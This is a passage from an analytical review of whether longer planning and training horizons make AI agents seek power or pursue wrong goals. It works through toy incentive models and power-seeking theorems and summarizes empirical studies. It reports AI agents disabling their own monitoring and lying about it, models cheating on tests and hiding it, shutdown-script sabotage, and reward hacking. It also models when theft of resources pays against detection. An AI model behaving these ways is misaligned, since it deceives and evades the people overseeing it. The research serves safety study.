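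Agents now finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they are much more persistent than the models of 2023. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as support for their view. They describe OpenAI's o1 as already showing driven behaviour in a computer-security test, although its developers had trained it to solve general puzzles, not to hack. But general skill rose over the same years, so the trend also fits Christiano's view that competence is what matters. The o1 example may even favour his view, since reasoning models learned largely from self-contained problems. Yudkowsky and Soares are tentative about which tasks require drive. They think an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, are less sure about cancer, and are fairly confident only that curing ageing would require such a tendency.

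A better argument is about what developers will choose. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* points out that companies have retrained lazy models to try harder, and that a tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from a tendency to persevere. Developers may therefore select for persistence even when a task doesn't require it.

Some evidence supports Christiano's expectation that models would want reward, or things that accompany it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from the book's website, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on its assigned problems and, according to users, sometimes hid this. METR found that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be mainly seeking information about how their test was scored. Both cases suggest aims that nobody assigned, but they do not show that the aims lasted beyond the task.

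Other misconduct looks more like pursuing the assigned task too far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, but describes OpenAI's own model as taking them "in pursuit of the user's goal". According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

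Soares could read these cases as a system removing a safeguard because it got in the way of finishing its work. Christiano could answer that the agents were still doing the job in the prompt but had misjudged its limits, so clearer instructions might have been enough. The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading, but a model that has learned to please its users might give one without any plan beyond the conversation. ABC News reports that OpenAI suspects "benign" over-persistence but does not yet have a satisfying explanation. If agents kept weakening their monitoring on unrelated jobs, even after clear instructions to leave it alone, that would point to a stable goal. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

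## How planning length and training length shape incentives

A model can complete long tasks without having a long-term goal, but some models may acquire one anyway. The goal's time horizon then affects what the model has reason to do. A resource that takes fifty minutes to acquire is of little use to an agent with an hour left, but may be very useful to one with a year left.

### When gaining a resource pays

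Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step by doing its ordinary work. It can instead spend k steps earning nothing while it acquires a resource, such as more computing power, and then earn g points per step. With N steps left, ordinary work brings N points and the investment brings g(N − k). The investment is better when g(N − k) > N, which rearranges to

N > gk / (g − 1)

An agent that works indefinitely but discounts later points by a factor γ per step faces a similar condition. Ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the investment is worth gγ^k/(1 − γ), so investing pays when

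γ > g^(−1/k)

For a resource that takes 10 steps to acquire, the thresholds are:

| Earnings after investing | Steps the agent must have left | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | more than 110 | above 0.991 |
| 1.5 times | more than 30 | above 0.960 |
| 2 times | more than 20 | above 0.933 |
| 10 times | more than 11.1 | above 0.794 |

As the horizon shortens, an agent loses its reason to seek small advantages before it loses its reason to seek large ones. The largest advantages, which safety researchers worry about most, stay worthwhile until the agent barely has time to acquire them.

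An agent that chooses by forecasting must both care about later points and foresee them, so N is the shorter of its goal horizon and its planning horizon. The same inequality applies to training. If training rewards the total over more than gk/(g − 1) steps, it favours investing even when the agent never looks ahead, and the agent may learn to invest out of habit.

With a long horizon, the agent can also invest repeatedly. Suppose it has 100 steps left, earns one point per step, and can double that rate each time it spends 10 steps gathering resources instead of earning. Never investing earns 100 points, investing once earns 180, and investing eight times earns 2⁸ × 20, or 5,120. The best plan spends at least 80 of the 100 steps gathering resources. Real resources run out and other people compete for them, so the returns would eventually fall.

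Most investments of this kind are harmless, such as a coding agent writing good tests before changing a program. Stealing a password is also an investment, but it carries a risk of getting caught. If people have a one-in-three chance of discovering the attempt after 10 steps and shutting the agent down, the expected multiplier for a doubling falls from 2 to 4/3, and the threshold rises from 20 steps to 40. If the chance is one in two or higher, the attempt is never worthwhile, however long the horizon. Good oversight can therefore remove the incentive to steal without limiting the horizon.

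Limits set in hours protect less than they seem to, because a faster agent takes more steps per hour. If each step takes a person an hour, spending ten steps to double later earnings is worthwhile only with more than 20 hours left. For an agent ten times as fast, the threshold is two hours. An eight-hour limit would give that agent 80 steps, enough to justify any ten-step investment that raises its later earnings by more than about 14%. Some delays, such as waiting for a delivery, do not shrink with the agent's speed. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that what counts as "short enough to be safe" depends on what a system can do in a given time, and that an AI might also tamper with the clock used to measure that time.

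Carlsmith also thinks short-sighted agents have less reason to keep power once they have it. In the toy case, an agent with three steps left gains nothing by spending five steps defending its resource. He adds that short-sightedness is a fairly coarse property, so developers may find it easier to instil and check than most other properties.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The toy case assumes that the resource helps with the agent's particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied whether something similar holds for most goals. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with a reward for being in each one. They considered agents that follow an optimal policy, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible.

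One definition of a state's power is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward there. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

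In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut down permanently. To define what is optimal for "most" reward functions, they take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many of these versions as the alternative is. Their conclusions differ in how they depend on the discount factor.

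| Conclusion | Discount factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping more options open tends to be optimal | Any | Proved, for environments with strict symmetries |
| Agents tend to avoid shutdown | 1 (average reward over unlimited time) | Proved, where the agent has other states to settle in |
| Agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense | Close to 1 | Conjectured |

The symmetry condition in the first row requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments satisfy it. Where it holds, the tendency depends only on whether the agent gives any weight to states after the next one. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and if all rewards come from the same distribution, the left and right rooms are equally likely to be best. When γ is even slightly above 0, the right-hand room is more likely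 to be best. This result therefore gives little reason to think the tendency grows steadily with the horizon.

The shutdown result depends on a long horizon. Over unlimited time, only the states where the agent ends up matter. The example has four states where the agent can stay forever, and shutdown is one of them. Turner and Tadepalli later showed, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reassigned versions of every reward function. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal. Turner and colleagues left open whether the shutdown result also holds for discount factors slightly below 1.

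Gaining power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

A more serious objection is that trained models are not optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Rewards change a model during training, but the model need not pursue reward afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli's paper relaxes the assumption of optimality. It covers decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, and finds the same tendency wherever changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes. If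 more of those outcomes require the agent to survive, more settings lead it to survive.

*The Veto Variable* also describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that a model is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals compatible with its training. Their result is closer to how developers make models, but it rests on assumptions about which goals training leaves possible. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether today's leading models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

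### From useful power to seized power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but thinks the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would take it at humanity's expense. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system that resists shutdown is also not necessarily trying to take over. Its resistance explains why a takeover would be hard to stop, but not why the system would attempt one.

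He also doubts that counting reward functions predicts behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents behaved this way, designers could easily retire them by offering Dreamland. But a sensible agent might instead regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state does little to show that they would avoid it.

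Training also does not assign goals at random. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with those values swapped, even though the theorem counts both versions equally. Thorstad thinks the same would be true of a capable system with reasonable training. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up research. This is weaker evidence because, as Carlsmith points out, a system may understand what people want without pursuing it.

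The Dreamland objection is strong against anyone who uses the theorems to estimate how likely an AI system is to seek power. It does not affect the toy case, which involves no counting. There, what matters is whether the agent has other concerns that compete with its earnings, and how those concerns extend over time. If the agent treats the harm done by its investment as a single loss of c points, investing pays when

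N > (gk + c) / (g − 1)

With k = 10 and g = 2, a loss of 1,000 points raises the threshold from 20 steps to 1,020. A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed penalty. But if the agent counts the harm as a loss of d points in every later step, because the people it has harmed stay harmed, the investment is never worthwhile when d is at least g − 1. Looking further ahead therefore does not make an agent more dangerous if it cares about people's future for as long as it cares about its own work.

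*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but finds that this idea is often little help in predicting what an agent will do. In many situations, no sensible measure of power ranks an agent's options, so an agent that seeks power could choose any of them. The idea is more predictive when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An ordinary coding agent rarely has such a chance, so its everyday behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do with one.

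### The span that training covers

Since an agent's goals come mainly from its training, the length of that training might limit how far ahead the goals reach. In his 2023 report, Carlsmith calls the training horizon the *incentivized episode*. If training starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1, this period may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no change to the model could depend on anything that happened after July 1.

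Carlsmith uses 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues to show that the period whose rewards training takes into account can differ from what developers call an episode. Each day, a simple agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treated each day as an episode. If training took account of only the current day's reward, the agent should have learned to take the point. It did learn this under policy-gradient training, which adjusts the agent directly towards actions that earned reward.

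Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the designers had set it to ignore rewards from later days. Carlsmith attributes this to the fact that an agent that often gives also often receives, so its average reward on days when it gives includes gifts from the day before. In another experiment, a method that trains a population of agents and selects among them also favoured giving. Developers therefore cannot guarantee a short training horizon just by dividing training into short episodes. They also have to check the algorithm, and preferably test it.

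One reader of Carlsmith's report argued that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, and that some things Carlsmith rules out by definition may be possible but rare. Carlsmith himself says the concept is hard to define precisely.

### Two ways of training for the long term

Suppose developers train a model on episodes that last a month. The updates depend on what happens up to a month after each action, but nothing directly pushes the model to care about next year. If it gives up reward this month to gain something next year, training penalises it. Carlsmith notes that the same argument applies to episodes of five minutes and episodes of a year.

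He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it then acquires a goal about the next decade, it already has many of the habits and beliefs needed to pursue it. He also suspects that a model used to caring about a whole year would more readily extend its concern to the indefinite future than one used to five minutes, but admits he cannot justify this.

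Long episodes could have the opposite effect, according to an earlier argument of Carlsmith's. When the real objective gives slow feedback, agents have an advantage if they pursue substitutes that give faster feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to get many steps right before it finds the exit, and it learns better if developers also reward it for finding things it could not predict. A model trained on month-long projects might likewise come to pursue signs of progress that appear within the hour. Its goal horizon would then be much shorter than its training horizon.

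Month-long episodes create some risk even if the model's goals never extend past the end of an episode. A model that optimizes for reward in the current episode has an incentive to help take control of the reward process if doing so would pay off within the month. With five-minute episodes, it would have that incentive only if doing so would pay off within five minutes.

Developers can also use short episodes to give a model long-term aims, as in the earlier example of rewarding an agent every few minutes for actions that look good for distant profits. If the supervisors judge well, a model that aims at those profits could score as well as one that aims to please the supervisors, or better, because it spends no effort thinking about them.

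Carlsmith gives two reasons to think this could produce a dangerous goal. First, the training makes the model think about the distant future, as long episodes do, but episode length no longer limits how far ahead the model looks. Second, the supervisors' predictions are less precise than the real outcomes would be. They may see that a strategy will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the great damage it will do to others, which a reward given after three years could take into account. Training would then fail to distinguish a goal of honest profit from a goal of profit by any means.

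This complicates Greenblatt's proposal of hourly ratings for a six-month project. Carlsmith's analysis suggests that the AI might learn to want the project's outcome instead of approval within the hour, especially if the ratings are accurate. Better supervision reduces the reward for deceiving the supervisor, but it also makes an AI with a long-term goal more likely to earn approval. A developer who wants an AI with short-term goals therefore cannot rely on the length of the training episode alone, because what the supervisors reward within the episode also matters.

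### Long-term goals from short-term training

Barak and Edelman are more optimistic about training with short-term objectives. They argue that such training will consistently produce a particular long-term goal only if the goal causes, or at least correlates with, success on the short-term objective. They consider an AI software developer that earns a reward whenever its code passes tests. After deployment, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on the current task and then collect easy rewards on later ones. Barak and Edelman think it would not do this, because training rewarded each task separately rather than the total.

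They give a similar example with GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is very likely to be "blah" again. A model optimised for total accuracy over a long text could write a few improbable "blahs" and then predict the rest almost perfectly, but GPT-3 does not do this.

GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, so its predictions could not change the text that came next, and it could not be rewarded for making that text easier to predict. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does affect what it sees next, and over hundreds of actions it can earn reward by making its later work easier. The GPT-3 example is therefore little evidence about such agents within an episode. The software example concerns gains across episodes, where experiments by Krueger and colleagues partly support Barak and Edelman.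 Writing a faulty test to help with future tasks is much like giving points to the next day's agent in those experiments. Policy-gradient training did not teach agents to give points away, but Q-learning sometimes did.

One reply to Barak and Edelman is that the correlation they require may be easy to obtain. Suppose a model has some long-term goal and understands that it is in training. Training may change the goal if the model scores badly, but a model that scores well keeps its goal and can pursue it later if developers deploy it. Almost any long-term goal would therefore give the model a reason to score well, whereas few short-term goals would, apart from wanting the score itself. Carlsmith similarly noted in 2021 that many objectives give a model instrumental reasons to behave well in training, but few make it value good behaviour for its own sake.

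If this is right, Barak and Edelman's condition can be true and still offer little reassurance. But the reply assumes that a long-term goal forms before training settles the model on something simpler, and that the model understands its situation well enough to protect the goal. Models without hidden aims might also perform better because they spend no effort on strategy. Carlsmith grants that the best performers might value what developers reward. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, though they think avoiding this would be easier than aligning an AI built to care about the long term.

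The two sides also address different questions. Barak and Edelman think humanity would lose control only if every powerful system had much the same long-term goal, and they doubt that short-term training would produce this. The reply shows at most that such training could give some systems long-term goals. How many such systems it would take for humanity to lose control depends on how well people and other AI systems could contain them.

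### Wanting reward now or later

Training may also lead a model to seek reward itself, as Christiano expects. An on-episode reward seeker seeks only the reward for its current attempt, while a beyond-episode reward seeker also seeks reward for later attempts or for other copies of the model.

An on-episode reward seeker, which seeks reward only within the current episode, may cheat whenever cheating earns more reward, but it has little reason to hide its motives. Developers could place it in an episode where bad behaviour really does earn more reward, give it good evidence of this, and see what it does. Revealing itself loses it nothing, because being withdrawn afterwards would not reduce its reward for that episode. Any attempt to seize control of its reward would have to succeed before the episode ended.

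A beyond-episode reward seeker would lose future reward if developers retrained or withdrew it, so it has a reason to behave well under test, and its copies have a reason to cover for one another. As in the toy case, good behaviour under test means giving up some reward now to get more later, and only a model that cares about later episodes has enough steps left to gain more than it gives up. That makes this kind of model harder to detect and more dangerous.

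Whether training produces a model that cares only about reward in the current episode, or one that also cares about reward in later episodes, depends partly on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose a model completes a task and then, in a separate episode, is rewarded for honestly reporting how it did so. If it cheated and cares about future reward, it may conceal the cheating so that developers do not close the loophole. It then loses reward on the report, and training pushes it towards caring only about the current episode. But if episodes are completely isolated, caring about later ones may never change what the model does, in which case training does not penalise it. Isolation prevents a model from learning to help its future copies, as developers intend, but it also removes a training pressure against wanting to help them.

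Other influences favour seeking reward beyond the episode over seeking it only within the episode. Language models learn from text that usually treats an AI system as a single individual, and developers train them to keep the same character in every conversation. A model might therefore interpret "my reward" as the reward of all its copies. Developers also discard models that misbehave openly, which tends to leave those that conceal their misbehaviour. After deployment, agents that leave notes for later copies could gradually spread a concern for future reward that was absent during training. The two goals differ little because both are about reward, so a model might move from one to the other quite easily.

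### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the length of training episodes and measured how far ahead the resulting models' goals reach. Several, including those by Motwani and colleagues, have varied the length of training tasks, but they measured skill. A model could get better at longer tasks after such training whether its goals concerned the near or distant future.

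Researchers could test this with an experiment based on the daily giving game. They could train copies of one model on the same kind of work with the same amount of computation, but assign credit over 10, 100 or 1,000 actions. Near the end of an episode, each copy could give up some reward for a resource that is useful only after the reset. If copies with longer training horizons made this trade more often, that would be direct evidence that training length affects goal length. To rule out habit, the researchers would also have to vary how long the resource takes to acquire and how much reward it yields. An agent that is weighing future reward should change its choice near the thresholds the formula gives, while one acting from habit should not.

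A model might refuse the resource for strategic reasons if it suspected a test, so a negative result would be more convincing in small models that cannot recognise a test. But small models may also be too simple to have long-term goals. Until someone runs such experiments, the claim that long training leads to long-term goals rests mostly on arguments that Carlsmith himself calls speculative in places.

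## How agents' conduct changes over longer runs

Nobody has measured whether longer training gives models longer-term goals, but several studies have measured how agents behave as their runs or histories get longer. Conduct could get worse for three reasons. A longer run gives an agent more chances to break a rule. The agent may lose track of early instructions. Or it may pursue a wrong goal more consistently, because the extra time makes it worthwhile to gather resources or hide its intentions. The argument about long-term goals predicts only this last change. An agent can break more rules because it has more chances to, or because it has forgotten its instructions, without having any goal its users don't share.

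### More occasions to break a rule

Suppose an agent has a chance q of breaking a rule at each step, and this chance never changes. Over n steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even though its aims don't change during the run. Ordinary task errors compound in the same way.

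Splitting the same work into shorter runs does not by itself lower the risk of a violation. Ten runs of 100 steps together carry the same 63% risk as one run of 1,000. Splitting the work reduces the harm only if someone reviews the agent's actions between runs, or if a violation does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a more general version in which the chance can vary and steps can affect one another. They count only the moments at which an agent could break a safety rule, such as when it is about to delete a file. Suppose that at the kth such moment, an agent that has behaved safely so far has at least a chance εₖ of a violation. The probability that it is still safe after n moments is at most

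(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ e^−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)

If the sum of the ε's grows without limit, the agent is certain to break the rule eventually. For example, if the chance of a violation at the kth moment is 1/(k + 1), the agent has only a 1% probability of being safe after 99 moments, and this keeps falling toward zero. But a violation isn't certain just because its chance stays above zero. If the chance is 1/(k + 1)², the agent has a 50% probability of never breaking the rule. The theorem doesn't establish which of these two cases real agents resemble, or whether a longer history makes a violation more likely at any given moment.

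### Rules that agents overlook

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of a longer history directly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After a stretch of harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the job. They call the failure GHOST when the agent breaks a rule that appears only earlier in the conversation but would have obeyed it if the user had repeated it.

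They built 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files, calendars, network requests and running scripts. Each had four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule. They ran every version five times per model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, reminder | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder |
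|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

In 11.5% of matched pairs with a long history, GPT-5.5 finished the task safely with a reminder and unsafely without one (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). For the other models, this share ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. A long history did little harm when the user repeated the rule, except in Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model that failed most of the tasks anyway.

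This design isolates the effect of a longer history unusually well because the model, task, tools and user's authority stay fixed. A one-line reminder removed nearly all of GPT-5.5's extra violations, which suggests that the long history had not given it a different goal. But the "long" history was only about 6,000 tokens, far less than an agent would accumulate over hours of work, and the design compares only two lengths, so it can't show whether the violation rate keeps rising.

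Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that copies relevant old rules into the latest request and has ordinary software check each action before it takes effect. With it, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 long-history runs and safely finished 94.0% of tasks, up from 76.3%. But 515 runs without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of about 0.6%, which would give an agent a 45% chance of at least one violation in 100 tasks.

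Much longer histories have less predictable effects. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. As they added random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the detailed results show it falling to about half its starting level. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

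Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but this did not make it more dangerous in this test, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer do even the harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the added refusals were unrelated to safety training. The model, task and tools again stayed fixed, but the added text was padding rather than a record of the agent's work, so the experiment varied the length of the context and not the length of the run. Chen and colleagues treat these as independent properties. Refusals rose in one model and fell in another, so the results do not support a general rule that safety training wears off as the context gets longer.

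### More turns under pressure

Users may also push an agent to break rules, and a longer conversation gives them more chances to do it. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work tasks, with another AI playing an impatient user. In one task, the agent saw in the original records that a building still needed a fire-safety inspection, but it marked the permit as fully inspected after the user pressed it three times to keep things moving.

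An AI judge rated 47.1% of all episodes unsafe. The rate was highest when the agent had misleading information (77.9%), followed by "long-horizon instability" (71.5%), "objective drift" (67.7%), giving in to outside inducements (64.7%) and harmful side effects (61.9%). Agents did better when they faced a clear boundary, such as an order to stop. People who labelled a sample of episodes agreed with the judge 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

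Episodes in the "long-horizon instability" category lasted at most four turns, so they provide little evidence about long runs. In a smaller but more informative experiment, Jia and colleagues ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns, keeping the model and instructions the same.

| Scenarios | Number | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |
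| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 categories | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |

The overall increase is probably not due to chance (p = 0.035), but it is much smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. If 43.3% of episodes go wrong within four turns at a constant rate, about 76% should go wrong within ten. The difference is partly because some episodes ended before the limit. Agents may also almost always fail some scenarios and almost never fail others, in which case extra turns change little. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe episodes, 55% had gone wrong by the second turn.

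The extra turns also added pressure from the user, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and pressure. The six-point increase is small compared with the differences between models. In the main tests, two Claude models behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of episodes, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in more than 80%.

### Drifting from the assigned goal

Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation where agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave these models the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued in the same direction.

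This resembles the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which models made more mistakes after seeing mistakes in their own history. *Inherited Goal Drift* compares histories by their content, not their length. Still, it suggests that length could matter, because a longer run allows more time for a bad example to enter the history and for the agent to follow it. Copying another agent's drift does not show that an agent has a hidden goal of its own.

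*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two causes of drift. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the model's later context, perhaps because the software trimmed the history. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns. The inbox agent is closer to binding drift, since the rule about deletions is still in its context but it doesn't apply it. Restoring the missing text would fix commitment drift, but fixing binding drift requires something that links the old rule to the current action.

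### Whether failures become more consistent

An agent with a wrong long-term goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like that, or whether models are a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

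Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every failure is the same, to 1, when the failures have no consistent direction.

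One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. When Sonnet 4 was asked one of the disconnection questions repeatedly, it gave a different response nearly every time.

Three comparisons bear on length, and they do not all point the same way:

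- **Different questions.** Questions on which models reasoned longer, and repairs on which they took more actions, had more incoherent errors. But models reason longer about harder questions, so this comparison does not hold difficulty fixed.
- **The same question.** Hägele and colleagues then divided the attempts at each question or repair at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This holds the model and task fixed, but nobody assigned the lengths, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.
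- **A larger reasoning budget.** When the researchers chose the amount of reasoning themselves by raising the models' budgets on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The researchers set the length only in the last of the three comparisons. It suggests that more reasoning does not itself make failures erratic, perhaps because it gives a model more opportunity to correct itself. Attempts that run long on their own do predict erratic failure. Averaging several answers also helped, with variance falling in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent cannot do this with an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a database.

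The results for model size were mixed too. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Incoherence rose with each step. Larger models got closer to the target, but bias fell faster with model size than variance did. The models seemed to learn what the target was sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

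### What erratic failure says about scheming

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a model that plans for years to escape human control is less likely, though accidents can still be severe. Their tasks had clear correct answers, however, and they worry that where developers specify the training objective badly, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve.

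RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this measure of incoherence has little to do with whether a system can pursue a goal. A model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. On the coding measure, if a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, its error of 1 − p is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Incoherence on that test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. If the model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its incoherence therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

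Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, also found cases in which the measure gives the opposite of the intuitive result. They report that most conventional measures of consistency improve with model size in the original study's data. They also argue that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour largely disappeared when researchers made clear that obeying the shutdown came first.

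Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations and asked each one 20 times. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, averaging the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Such models are therefore poor stand-ins for a model that schemes coherently. But each question was a single prompt, so the results do not show that the leading models would stay consistent over a thousand actions.

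A reply on behalf of the *Hot Mess* researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the measure by arguing that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to change how that error divides into bias and variance, so better performance on long tasks does not show which kind of error will remain.

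His point is right, but the conclusion about schemers still does not follow. RobertM notes that a deceptive model would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. It would try to answer science questions and repair programs correctly, and the errors it still made would be ordinary mistakes. The study is better evidence against the cruder view that models already pursue one wrong goal openly and push every task towards it.

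### Length without a long-term goal

These studies support a modest version of the danger claim. Longer runs give agents more chances to break rules, and longer histories can make them overlook rules they would otherwise follow. Both effects can cause serious harm, but reminders and checks on individual actions reduce them without changing the agent's goals. The effects also depend on run length and context, whereas the danger claim is mainly about the goal horizon.

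None of the studies tests whether a longer run makes an agent pursue a wrong goal more consistently. Such a test would give one model the same task and access with different amounts of time left, and repeat the rules throughout. If agents were breaking rules only because they forgot them, the reminders should remove most of the extra violations. If they had a long-term goal, they should keep breaking rules, mainly to get things that would be useful later, such as extra access or weaker monitoring, and should do so more often when more time remains. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued an aim nobody had assigned, but without such a comparison, the incident cannot show that the length of their runs was responsible.

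Forgetfulness may offer some protection, since an agent that loses track of its user's goal would probably also lose track of a secret plan. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception. Recent models already hold their goals better in the paper's trading simulation. As developers reduce this forgetfulness, agents will break fewer rules by accident, but any agent that acquires a wrong long-term goal will be better able to pursue it.

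## Dangers that arise without long horizons

If danger grows mainly with horizon length, agents with short horizons should do little serious harm. Several recent studies and incidents test this prediction. In some, the training or the runs were short. In others, the runs were long, but skill, speed or the number of agents seems to have mattered more than length.

### Broad misalignment from short coding tasks

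In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on extra documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks on which they knew the tricks would work, and the model learned to cheat.

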